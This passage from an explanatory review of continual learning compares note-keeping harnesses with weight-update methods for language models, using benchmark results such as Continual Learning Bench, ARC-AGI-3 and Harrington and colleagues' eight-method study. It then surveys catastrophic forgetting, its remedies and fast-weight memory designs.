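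A third problem is that the context fills up. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) set aside 75,776 tokens of context for whole past attempts at fixing bugs. The harness removed the oldest attempts to make room for new ones, and by the last of 22 bugs, the space held attempts at only about six of the previous 21. That is roughly 12,000 tokens per bug, so a context of a million tokens would hold attempts at about 85 bugs. A one-line lesson takes up far less room, but someone has to work out what it should say.

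### The same model with and without its past

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't prove that a system learned anything, because a strong model may do well on every task from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every task. They report

gain = (average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without).

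On the database task, a model's score for a question is the share of its 15 exploratory queries that it leaves unused. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it. Memory therefore closed 43.6% of the gap to a perfect score, a gain calculated as (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205).

The other five tasks were fixing code, mapping radio transmitters, forecasting sales, estimating survival from clinical studies, and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits. Averaged over all six, the largest gain was 25.4%, for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The fairest comparison between methods uses a single model, GPT-5.4:

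| Memory given to GPT-5.4 | Average gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| One long conversation with compaction (Codex) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| Playbook (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

None of the dedicated memory systems clearly improved on keeping the plain history. The paper's conclusion that the plain history beats them is a little too strong, since Mem0 did just as well with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error on those two figures are 6 and 9 percentage points. The tasks also favour keeping everything, because each has only 12 to 120 problems, while the history from months of work would no longer fit in the context window.

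Memory helped most where the earlier record contained what the model needed. Radio transmitters, for example, can fall silent for long periods. A model that remembers earlier scans keeps the silent transmitters on its map, while one that sees only the latest scan misses them. No system gained much from memory in the clinical studies, where a model has to combine evidence from differently designed studies and avoid being misled by chance patterns.

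Notes could also seriously hurt performance. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 points with a notepad, compared with 317 without memory. The score without memory comes from a single run, and luck matters in poker, but a drop that large is hard to explain by luck alone. In sales forecasting, the same kind of notepad raised the model's total from 4.3 to 10.1 out of a possible 12, the best result of any system.

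The transcripts show some of what goes wrong. In one sales task, after a forecast scored 0.945 out of 1, the model concluded that it had predicted too many sales in New York. It then forecast that a bed frame would sell about 230 units a year for the next five years. When that forecast scored 0.936, the model concluded that it had predicted too few, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. It had years of sales figures but gave more weight to the latest score. In a clinical task, the model had in memory measurements relevant to 28 groups of patients, but it dismissed those groups as belonging to a different study and gave all of them the same estimate.

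Asawa and colleagues also found that models often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early in the database task, even after learning that their answers were wrong. A better way of storing notes wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in how the model weighs new evidence against old.

### Replaying past attempts

Mirtaheri and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego compared keeping memory in a model's context with changing its weights. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The model fixed bugs in xarray, a Python library; managed files by calling functions in simulated apps; took measurements in a text-based laboratory; and repaired faulty SQL for a financial database.

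The model made 16 separate attempts at each task, and the researchers counted how many succeeded. After that count, the harness saved the best attempt and its result for the model to reread on later tasks. The model then had a second round at the same task, which gave it more experience but didn't count towards the score. Every scored attempt was therefore at a task the model hadn't tried before, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

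The weight updates used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described in the previous section, to train a small set of added weights after each round. These are the success rates when the harness kept only successful attempts and stopped adding more once the space was full:

| Environment | No memory | Past attempts in context | Weight updates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray bugs | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
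| File management | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory measurements | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| SQL repairs | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Rereading past attempts accounts for most of the improvement. The extra 2.2 points from adding weight updates are less certain, because the standard errors of the two averages are 1.0 and 1.3 points and the combination came out ahead in only 13 or 14 of 20 direct comparisons. Weight updates helped more when the harness also kept the best failed attempts, raising the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and coming out ahead in all 20 comparisons. The update method also matters. Self-distillation, which trains the model to match the predictions it makes after seeing a successful attempt or feedback, scored 27.1% on its own, slightly worse than doing nothing.

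Some of the gain in file management may come from near-repetition, since the 21 tasks are three variants each of seven templates. The xarray bugs are separate reports from a real project, so copying can't explain the gain there as easily. All four environments give the model better experience than it would get in most jobs, such as editing video for a client, because it gets 16 tries at a time and an automatic grader picks the best one.

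Records of the model's actions show both a benefit and a drawback of memory. With past attempts in its context, the model searched the xarray code less, looked up app instructions less, spent less time exploring the laboratory and finished more of its attempts. But it also began to skip checks that depended on the current task. In the SQL environment, it increasingly submitted repairs without querying the database.

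One file management task asked the model to split a $119 electricity bill equally between the user and three roommates. In one attempt with memory alone, the model read the bill correctly but requested $31.25 from each roommate (a quarter of $125) and submitted without checking the requests. A model with both memory and weight updates calculated the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. With memory alone, 10 of 16 attempts succeeded, compared with all 16 with both.

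Adding GRPO brought back many of the checks but not the unnecessary searching. This makes sense because GRPO rewards any attempt that passes the grader, whether or not it resembles the old ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues don't claim that the checks caused the higher scores, since they never forced the model to check or stopped it from checking. In one SQL task, every attempt failed whether or not the model had tested its answer, because the grader required a row order that the instructions didn't mention.

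### An exam without a control

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests systems on longer, more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that a system must pass in order. In one task, a chip team uses an old processor design. The system first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then uses this list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. The models are frozen, but their harnesses keep notes and skills from one task to the next.

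The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 286 of the 600 levels (47.7%) and completed 28 tasks (23.3%). It was allowed one revision at each level after feedback on a failed submission, and without that revision it passed 42.2% of levels. To pass a level, a system must meet every criterion, and there are about 27 per level on average. A system that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would therefore pass only 44% of levels.

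Opus 5 passed the first level in 103 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. Of the tasks that reached each later level, it passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. Later levels have more criteria, so experience may have been helping, but the tasks that got that far may also have been the easier ones. A run in which the harness's memory was cleared before each new task would help to tell these explanations apart. The CLE team describes this comparison but doesn't include it in its main results. Even in that run, files and application records would persist from one level to the next, so a system with no notes could open its own earlier report and carry on from there.

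The choice of harness matters. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of levels on average, while OpenClaw passed 16.8%. But harnesses also differ in how they use tools and manage long jobs, so memory may explain only part of the difference. Although the exam is good evidence that systems with notes still fail at much professional work, we can infer little from it about how much the notes contribute.

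### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a single game. The player sees a turn-based puzzle with no instructions and has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. To set a baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. Scoring compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median among the people who completed it, so a model that solves a level after much trial and error scores worse than one that works out the rules quickly.

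Of Astra's two scores in the previous section, 62.7% came from the standard harness and 99.9% from the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's context features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the Provider Adapter, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The harnesses differ in what they preserve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness worked in July. It discarded the model's private chain of thought after each move. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the public games, these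 changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. OpenAI sells the features it was recommending, but its explanation is plausible because a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the game again on every move.

Both harnesses give Astra memory, so the gap between its two scores doesn't measure the value of having memory. With the standard harness, Astra chose what to write down and developed a compact shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The scores therefore compare two kinds of memory, and the harnesses differ in at least two ways, kept reasoning and compaction. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning kept, so the standard harness puts them in conditions they weren't trained in.

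The results at lower reasoning settings make the cause harder to identify. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. If keeping the reasoning explained the whole difference, the gap should have nearly disappeared at this setting, where there should be little reasoning to keep.

Reports also confuse differences between models with differences between harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so much of the improvement came from the model. Strands Agents, which develops a harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, a model that scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. A vendor's own result deserves less weight, but this one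 also suggests that scores depend on the harness. A low score can reflect information the harness discarded as much as the model's ability to learn.

ARC-AGI-3 also leaves the longer-term question open. The memory it involves helps a model get through one game, but the scores don't measure whether playing one game makes the model better at the next.

### Facts and skills

Patel's saxophone student had instructions and still couldn't play. The similar objection to notes is that they can record facts, such as which prices are in cents, but not skill. Some evidence fits this. In *Continual Learning Bench*, memory helped most with databases, transmitters and sales figures, where the record already contained much of the lesson, and helped little where the model had to develop better judgement. These tests also haven't lasted nearly as long as six months in a job. Opus 5 worked for about 59 hours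 in its longer run through the *Continual Learning Exam*.

The best reply comes from in-context learning. A model can pick up a way of working from examples even if nobody has stated the rule, so it can learn more from a record of past attempts than the facts in it. Mirtaheri and colleagues took the memories a model had collected in one environment and gave them to the original, untrained model in another. Memories from measuring temperatures, sorting files and repairing SQL each improved the model's success at fixing bugs in xarray, though they contained no facts about those bugs. Something about how to work had carried over, but the researchers didn't identify what. It may have been as mundane as submitting an answer before running out of turns. The same kind of transfer made the model worse at file management, so a way of working that helps in one environment can hurt in another.

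Some skills can also be stored as programs. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness that let it run code, Astra built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrol movements, then checked the predictions against what happened. A saved program performs a procedure the same way every time, without relying on the model to follow each step. This works for skills that someone can spell out, but it is much less clear how a model would write a program for an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy.

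The skipped checks suggest that models can't yet learn everything from context that they can from training. Rereading old attempts made the model more prone to shortcuts, while training on graded results made it more careful. The training was partly useful even without the memories. When Mirtaheri and colleagues retested one of their systems on the xarray bugs, it succeeded 43.8% of the time with both its memories and its new weights, 32.1% with the weights alone and 23.6% with the memories alone. The system had already worked on those bugs, so it may have partly been remembering the answers.

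Other comparisons disagree about whether in-context learning or updating the weights works better. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a study led by Andrew Lampinen in which in-context learning could generalise more flexibly than fine-tuning, and one led by Kion Fallah in which weight updates did better at following adversarial instructions. The answer probably depends on how the weights are updated. Harrington and colleagues examined this by comparing prompt-based, supervised and reinforcement-learning methods.

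## Updating the weights without losing earlier knowledge

A system that learns by changing its weights doesn't need to fit its experience into a context, but every change can damage something it already knew. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first reported this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Their network learned one set of simple sums, then lost them while learning another. This happens because ordinary training on a new task doesn't take errors on the old ones into account.

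### One weight, then two

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A brings w to 1, where A's error is 0. Training on B alone then moves w to 3, which lowers B's error from 4 to 0 but raises A's from 0 to 4.

Adding a penalty of (w − 1)² for moving w away from 1 helps a little. Training now minimises (w − 3)² + (w − 1)², so w settles at 2, with an error of 1 on each task. A stronger penalty would lower the error on A but raise it on B, and a weaker one would do the reverse. No penalty can eliminate both errors, because w can't be 1 and 3 at once.

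A second weight removes the conflict. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has input (1, 0) and target 1, so it depends only on w₁, and w₂ stays at 0. Task B has input (1, 1) and target 3, so the two weights must add up to 3. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the network does both tasks perfectly.

Ordinary training on B still misses this solution. The gradient is the same for both weights, so w₁ rises from 1 to 2 and w₂ from 0 to 1, which raises the error on A to 1. Penalising both changes equally leaves an error of about 0.44 on each task. To learn B without losing A, training must hold w₁ in place and let w₂ move. A large network has many weights that matter little to any one task, so the practical problem is finding them.

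### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, which means training on old examples along with the new ones. In the two-weight network, training on A and B together leads to the perfect solution. But *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out that the stored data must grow with the number of tasks. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a modern language model goes through several rounds of training, so replay has to preserve both its general knowledge and its ability to follow instructions.

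Replaying a small amount of old data can be enough to prevent most forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe for training existing models on new text, which raises the step size again and mixes in a little of the original data. Other researchers tested it on models with 405 million and 10 billion weights, and the models lost almost none of their earlier performance. This suits a company that still has the original data, but people who download an open model often don't have it.

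### Protecting important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which works out how much each weight matters to the old task and resists changes to the important ones. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

L_B is the loss on task B, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply A's loss would rise if weight i moved. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly where Fᵢ is larger. In the two-weight example, F is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so training can change w₂ without penalty and finds the perfect solution.

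The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight preserved the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second properly. Elastic weight consolidation let it remember the first and learn the second. The researchers also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with each game's score capped at 1 point for human-level play. Agents without the penalty never reached a total of 1, while agents with it learned several games. The agents also replayed recent experience from each game and had a few weights reserved for each one, so the penalty was not the only thing helping them.

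Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and again found much less forgetting, with slightly slower learning of new tasks. Protecting earlier knowledge can make new tasks harder to learn. In the two-weight network, once A and B have fixed both weights, a third task that needs w₂ to be 5 has no spare weight to use. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* that reliably estimating the importance of each weight in a large language model also takes a lot of computation.

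### Adding small adapters

Another approach keeps the old weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones. A weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns contains about 4.2 million numbers. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, freezes this matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, for example 2,048 by 32 and 32 by 2,048, which contain about 131,000 numbers in total.

Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but it also removes the new knowledge. A system with a separate adapter for each task has to choose which one to load. If it instead keeps training the same adapter, the tasks can interfere again. Small adapters also have limited capacity. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that LoRA forgets less than full training but also learns less.

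### Writing to a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots. The model uses only 128 of them for each token. Each slot contains trainable numbers, so the pool is part of the weights, but storing a new fact requires changing only a few slots.

Updating every slot that a fact uses still causes forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. It gives slot i the score

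(share of the new text's slot uses that go to i) × log((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)),

where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. With 1,000 batches, a slot that appears in all of them scores zero, while one that appears in nine has its share multiplied by 4.6. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores. A single fact can take up very little room. To learn that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna, the model had to change just 25 slots.

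The researchers taught models 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested them on a separate set of factual questions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% after training all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well. The ordinary model's score started at only about 0.14 out of 1, so these percentages represent small absolute changes. Sparse memory was also trained with a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but it still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one.

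The original method needs a model with memory slots built in from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models. It also reports little forgetting, whereas training all the weights severely damaged performance on school maths problems. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking up documents is already a natural way to handle facts. They want models to get better at coding by learning from mistakes, but their tests don't show whether a few slots could store a skill.

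### Learning from a better-informed copy

Self-distillation fine-tuning uses a model's ability to learn from its context to decide how to change its weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both student and teacher:

1. The student sees a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question along with an expert's answer, and computes how likely it would be to write each token of the student's answer.
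3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For example, if the student gives a useful token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, training raises the student's probability. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing average of the student's, because training became unstable when the student's weights were copied directly to the teacher.

The method should forget less because the teacher's answers stay close to what the model would have written. On a tool-use task, the teacher's distance from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the expert answers. The teacher got every example right, up from 42% without the expert's answer. Having seen the answer makes the perfect score less impressive, but the reasoning was also sound in all 50 cases the researchers read.

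They then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost each skill when training moved on to the next, while with self-distillation it kept all three. Self-distillation was also the only method that taught the model a new task without a significant loss on six general tests, although the researchers say some forgetting remains. In another experiment, they trained a reasoning model on medical answers that included no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%.

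The method also worked for new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of new questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. An unchanged model given the right article scored 91% on the first set and 100% on the indirect questions, so a system with good notes would have done about as well.

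Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs expert answers and a model that learns well from context. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, but one with 14 billion did seven points better. Models sometimes also learned from the teacher to start with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes near-seamless continual learning as a claimed benefit of these methods, and that caution seems right. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests on agent tasks, a form of self-distillation did slightly worse than no training.

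### Letting the model choose where to write

Wang and colleagues trained a model to read each new passage and list up to ten of its own 28 layers to store it in. Software then trains adapters on those layers, using the passage and statements that follow from it, and merges the adapters into the main weights.

To teach the model to choose well, the researchers had it propose ten lists for each passage. They tried each list on a copy of the model and scored it by

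accuracy on the new passage − average loss of accuracy on earlier passages.

They kept the best update, moved on to the next passage, and later trained the original model to prefer the lists that had scored higher. After two rounds of 50 passages, they tested it on 100 new ones. The questions came without the passages, so the answers had to come from the weights:

| Method | Accuracy right after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
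|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL (the model writes its own training material) | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Chosen layers, with no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Chosen layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The first row is more important than the improvement over SEAL that Wang and colleagues emphasise. The unchanged model answered 28.2% of the questions from what it already knew. After 100 updates, even the best system scored lower than that on the passages it had studied. Choosing the layers helped the model learn each passage but hardly affected how much it remembered at the end. The final score was 0.4 points higher than with always using the last ten layers, with a standard error of 1.3.

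The method did better on long documents. After the model wrote a document into its weights piece by piece, it answered 42.3% of questions correctly, compared with 38.0% when it had the full text in context. But this test used only 40 documents, and on 20 longer ones the lead shrank to 1.5 points. Training the chooser is also slow, because the software has to try every proposed update. With more rounds the choices became repetitive, and one version eventually produced only five different lists for 100 passages.

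### Eight methods on the same model

These experiments use different models and tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with its written reasoning turned off. The model went through several stages of learning, and after each one the researchers tested it on all of them. They define two measures for K stages:

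backward transfer = average of (R_K,k − R_k,k) for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of (R_k−1,k − R_0,k) for k = 2 to K

R_i,k is the accuracy on stage k after learning stages 1 to i, and R_0,k is the original model's accuracy. Suppose a model learns tool use, then finance, then biology. If its accuracy on tool use drops from 60% just after that stage to 54% after the last stage, and its accuracy on finance drops from 50% to 48%, backward transfer is −4 points, which indicates forgetting. If learning tool use had raised its accuracy on finance from 30% to 33% before the finance stage, and the first two stages had raised its accuracy on biology from 40% to 41%, forward transfer is +2 points, which means that earlier learning helped with later tasks.

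The first test used these three subjects, with 500 training examples each. The second used facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and a set of facts that stayed the same.

| Method | What it changes | New subjects | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The model's instructions | Large gain in finance, almost all lost after biology | Largest gain, but stable facts suffered |
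| ACE | A written playbook | Similar, but milder | Similar, but milder |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All weights, by copying answers | Ended below its starting score in at least one subject | No gain on cleaned data |
| Self-distillation | All weights, staying close to the earlier model | Ended at or above its starting score in all three | No gain on cleaned data |
| GRPO | All weights, using scored attempts | Ended below its starting score in at least one subject | Best overall among the methods that train weights |
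| SDPO | All weights, by preferring its better answers | Gains in finance and biology | Small gain on the last month of cleaned data |
| Cartridges | A small trained cache for each stage | Flat or falling | Little effect |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, reset after each input | Flat or falling | Little effect |

Forgetting with GEPA differs from forgetting caused by changes to a network's weights. GEPA changes only the instructions, so restoring the old ones would bring back the old performance. The test carried forward only one set of instructions, but a practical system could save several and load the right one. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero, so a low score could reflect a formatting error rather than lost knowledge. Hou and colleagues describe similar "spurious forgetting" in other research, where a model no longer responds as a task requires but the knowledge can be recovered.

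The test of changed facts addresses the opposite danger, which Harrington and colleagues call "catastrophic memorizing", a model's failure to replace an outdated belief without disturbing its other knowledge. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 out of 1 in the last month, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on changed facts without this trade-off.

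Many of the Wikipedia changes only altered formatting or the order of lists. A follow-up in the paper's appendix filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, and most of the damage to stable facts disappeared. Self-distillation still failed to learn the changed facts but no longer harmed the others, while GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last month. The evidence that some methods fail to update beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they corrupt unrelated ones.

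Even the failure to update may partly reflect how the test was set up. The weights were trained for only about 16 steps per stage, and the self-distillation differed from Shenfeld and colleagues' method. Its teacher was the model from the previous stage, which would naturally reproduce old answers, whereas Shenfeld's teacher is given the new answer. The paper also lists 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing in each month. If these sets don't overlap, training on the first could hardly help the model learn the facts in the second.

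In a third test, the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO and both prompt-based methods got worse on future years, while self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy. But by then only one future year of 50 reports remained, and random guessing would do that well about 6% of the time.

The researchers also tested chains of actions in a Gmail-like app, using different models. A 32-billion-weight model completed 46.5% of three-step chains with a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts, up from 32.4%. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40.0%, but that model learned from a stronger model's successes rather than from its own experience.

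Harrington and colleagues conclude that different kinds of change call for different ways of learning. This seems reasonable, though the tests are too small to rank the eight methods with confidence.

### When a network stops learning

Besides forgetting old abilities, a network can lose its ability to learn new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Richard Sutton, who considers forgetting curable, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Nature* that documented this loss.

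A single unit can illustrate one way it can happen. Suppose a unit outputs 2x + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its inputs range from 0 to 4. With b = 0, it responds to every positive input. If training lowers b to −10, it outputs 0 for all of these inputs. A small change to b or to the weight of 2 then doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and training can't make the unit respond again unless its inputs change. A network with many such units has fewer left that can learn.

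Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, says that two common techniques substantially reduce loss of plasticity: layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate the problem by switching abruptly between tasks, whereas the real world usually changes more gradually.

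### Lampinen's case for cumulative learning

Lampinen argues that the field concentrated on the wrong problem. For years, researchers studied forgetting in small networks trained on many tasks, but in larger networks, learning one task interferes less with others, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights. Training on a broad range of data beforehand also helps. Developers already take language models through several very different stages of training, from predicting web text to reinforcement learning, and he says this wouldn't work if forgetting were as severe as the early experiments suggested.

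The evidence on size is mixed, as Hou and colleagues cite a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which forgetting was worse in larger models. Developers can mix old data into the training, test each version and discard a bad one, so their success shows that forgetting is manageable under supervision. A system that updated its own weights every night would have to do this checking itself. Lampinen's argument therefore applies better to AI companies updating their models than to models that learn on their own.

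He thinks the more important gap is in cumulative learning, where each thing learned helps with the next. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and the new one may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they can't always learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest. They can often pick up a task in context, but no general method exists for carrying what they learned beyond that context.

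Lampinen describes two possible approaches. The first combines existing methods, so that systems keep notes and later train them into the weights, much as Dorovatas and colleagues propose. The main obstacles may then be cost and the difficulty of updating models separately for each user. The second is to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights, which may prove necessary. Changes in the brain's connections can last from milliseconds to a lifetime, and Nested Learning is a similar design that updates different weights at different rates. He adds that some goals may not require continual learning, since a model could produce new mathematics even if it learned a new field less efficiently than a mathematician.

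Cumulative learning is closely related to recursive self-improvement, which requires earlier gains to make later ones easier. Harrington and colleagues' test of new subjects was unlikely to show this effect, because they deliberately chose three subjects with little in common. A more direct test would teach a model bookkeeping, then tax, then auditing, and measure whether it needed fewer examples to learn auditing than a model that started with auditing.

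## Networks with a memory that is trained while they run

The methods in the previous section change a network's weights in separate rounds of training. Other designs include a part that keeps learning while the network reads. The idea is older than the transformer, and researchers have returned to it because attention takes a lot of computation on long texts.

### From fast weights to transformers

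In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a pair of networks. The first has ordinary weights, which change only in training. For each input, it produces changes to the second network's weights, called fast weights. These weights serve as a short-term memory because they make the second network's response depend on recent inputs.

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network whose cells keep their values until learned gates let in new ones. In artificial tests, it learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart, which earlier recurrent networks couldn't do. LSTMs later became the usual choice for speech recognition and machine translation.

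DeepMind gave networks a separate memory. Its Neural Turing Machine (2014) could read and write rows in a table of numbers. It learned from examples to copy and sort lists, and could copy lists longer than any in its training. The Differentiable Neural Computer (2016) also kept track of which rows were free and the order in which it had written to rows. After training on randomly generated maps, it could find routes on the London Underground.

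All of these networks must process their inputs in order, because each state of the memory depends on the one before. A transformer has no such state, so it can train on every position of a text at once, which suits modern chips much better. It also keeps a separate entry for each token instead of compressing them all into a fixed-size memory. Networks that wrote to tables were also hard to train, and after 2017 transformers displaced the older designs for language tasks.

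Doubling the length of a text doubles the size of the key-value cache and quadruples the total work of attention. A memory of fixed size avoids both.

### Storing a pair in one step

Most of the new designs build on a simple operation. The memory is a matrix M, a grid of numbers, which should return the value v when the network multiplies it by the key k. As in attention, the network computes a key and a value from each token. When a new pair arrives, it takes one gradient step on the squared error ‖Mk − v‖²:

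M′ = M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ.

Here β is twice the step size, and v − Mk is the difference between the correct value and the one M returns. Multiplying by kᵀ spreads the correction over the columns of M in proportion to the key's entries. If the key has length 1 and β = 1, one step removes the error for that pair.

Suppose M starts as zeros. The first key is (1, 0) and its value is (5, 10), so after one step the rows of M are (5, 0) and (10, 0). The second key is (0, 1) and its value is (8, 1), so after another step the rows are (5, 8) and (10, 1). M now returns the right value for both keys, because the keys are at right angles and each has its own column.

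If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), it points partly in the same direction as the first, and M returns (3, 6) for it before the second step. The target is still (8, 1), so the step corrects an error of (5, −5), and the rows become (8, 4) and (7, −4). M now returns (8, 1) for the second key, but its output for the first key has changed from (5, 10) to (8, 7), which is a very small example of catastrophic forgetting.

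A matrix with rows (5, 6.25) and (10, −6.25) would return both values exactly. Repeated passes through the two pairs would approach this matrix, since each further pass cuts the remaining error to 36% of its previous size. But a network that reads a text once makes only one pass.

M can't store three unrelated pairs exactly. Once it returns (5, 10) for (1, 0) and (8, 1) for (0, 1), it must return (9.4, 6.8) for (0.6, 0.8), even if the correct value is different. In general, a matrix for keys of 128 numbers can store at most 128 unrelated pairs exactly. A model has many such matrices, but new pairs keep arriving throughout a long text.

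Many designs therefore let old content fade. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, give a simple version of the update, M′ = αM + βvkᵀ, where α and β are between 0 and 1. It adds the new value without subtracting what M already returns. If the value for the key (1, 0) changes from (5, 10) to (8, 1), and α and β are close to 1, the updated memory returns about (13, 11), the sum of the old and new values. The error-correcting step returns (8, 1). Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, point out that the error-correcting step is the rule behind DeltaNet, a modern recurrent design.

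### Small networks as memories

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) extends the idea by using a small network as the memory and training it as the text comes in. In the paper's TTT-Linear layer the memory is a matrix, while in TTT-MLP it is a two-layer network whose middle layer is four times as wide as its input. Ordinary training sets how the model makes keys and values, which weights the memory starts with, and how large a step each token causes. The step size is

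η(x) = η_base × σ(a · x),

where a is a trained list of numbers and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the same gradient, a token with σ = 0.9 changes the memory nine times as much as one with σ = 0.1.

Tandon and colleagues tested a later version of these layers in a model with 760 million weights. Its loss on web text was 2.818, compared with 2.827 for a similar model without the trained memory, so it gave the right token about 0.9% more probability. The texts were only 8,000 tokens long and attention could reach every token, so this comparison doesn't show how well the memory replaces attention.

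Google's *Titans* (2025) adds momentum and forgetting. At each token its memory changes by

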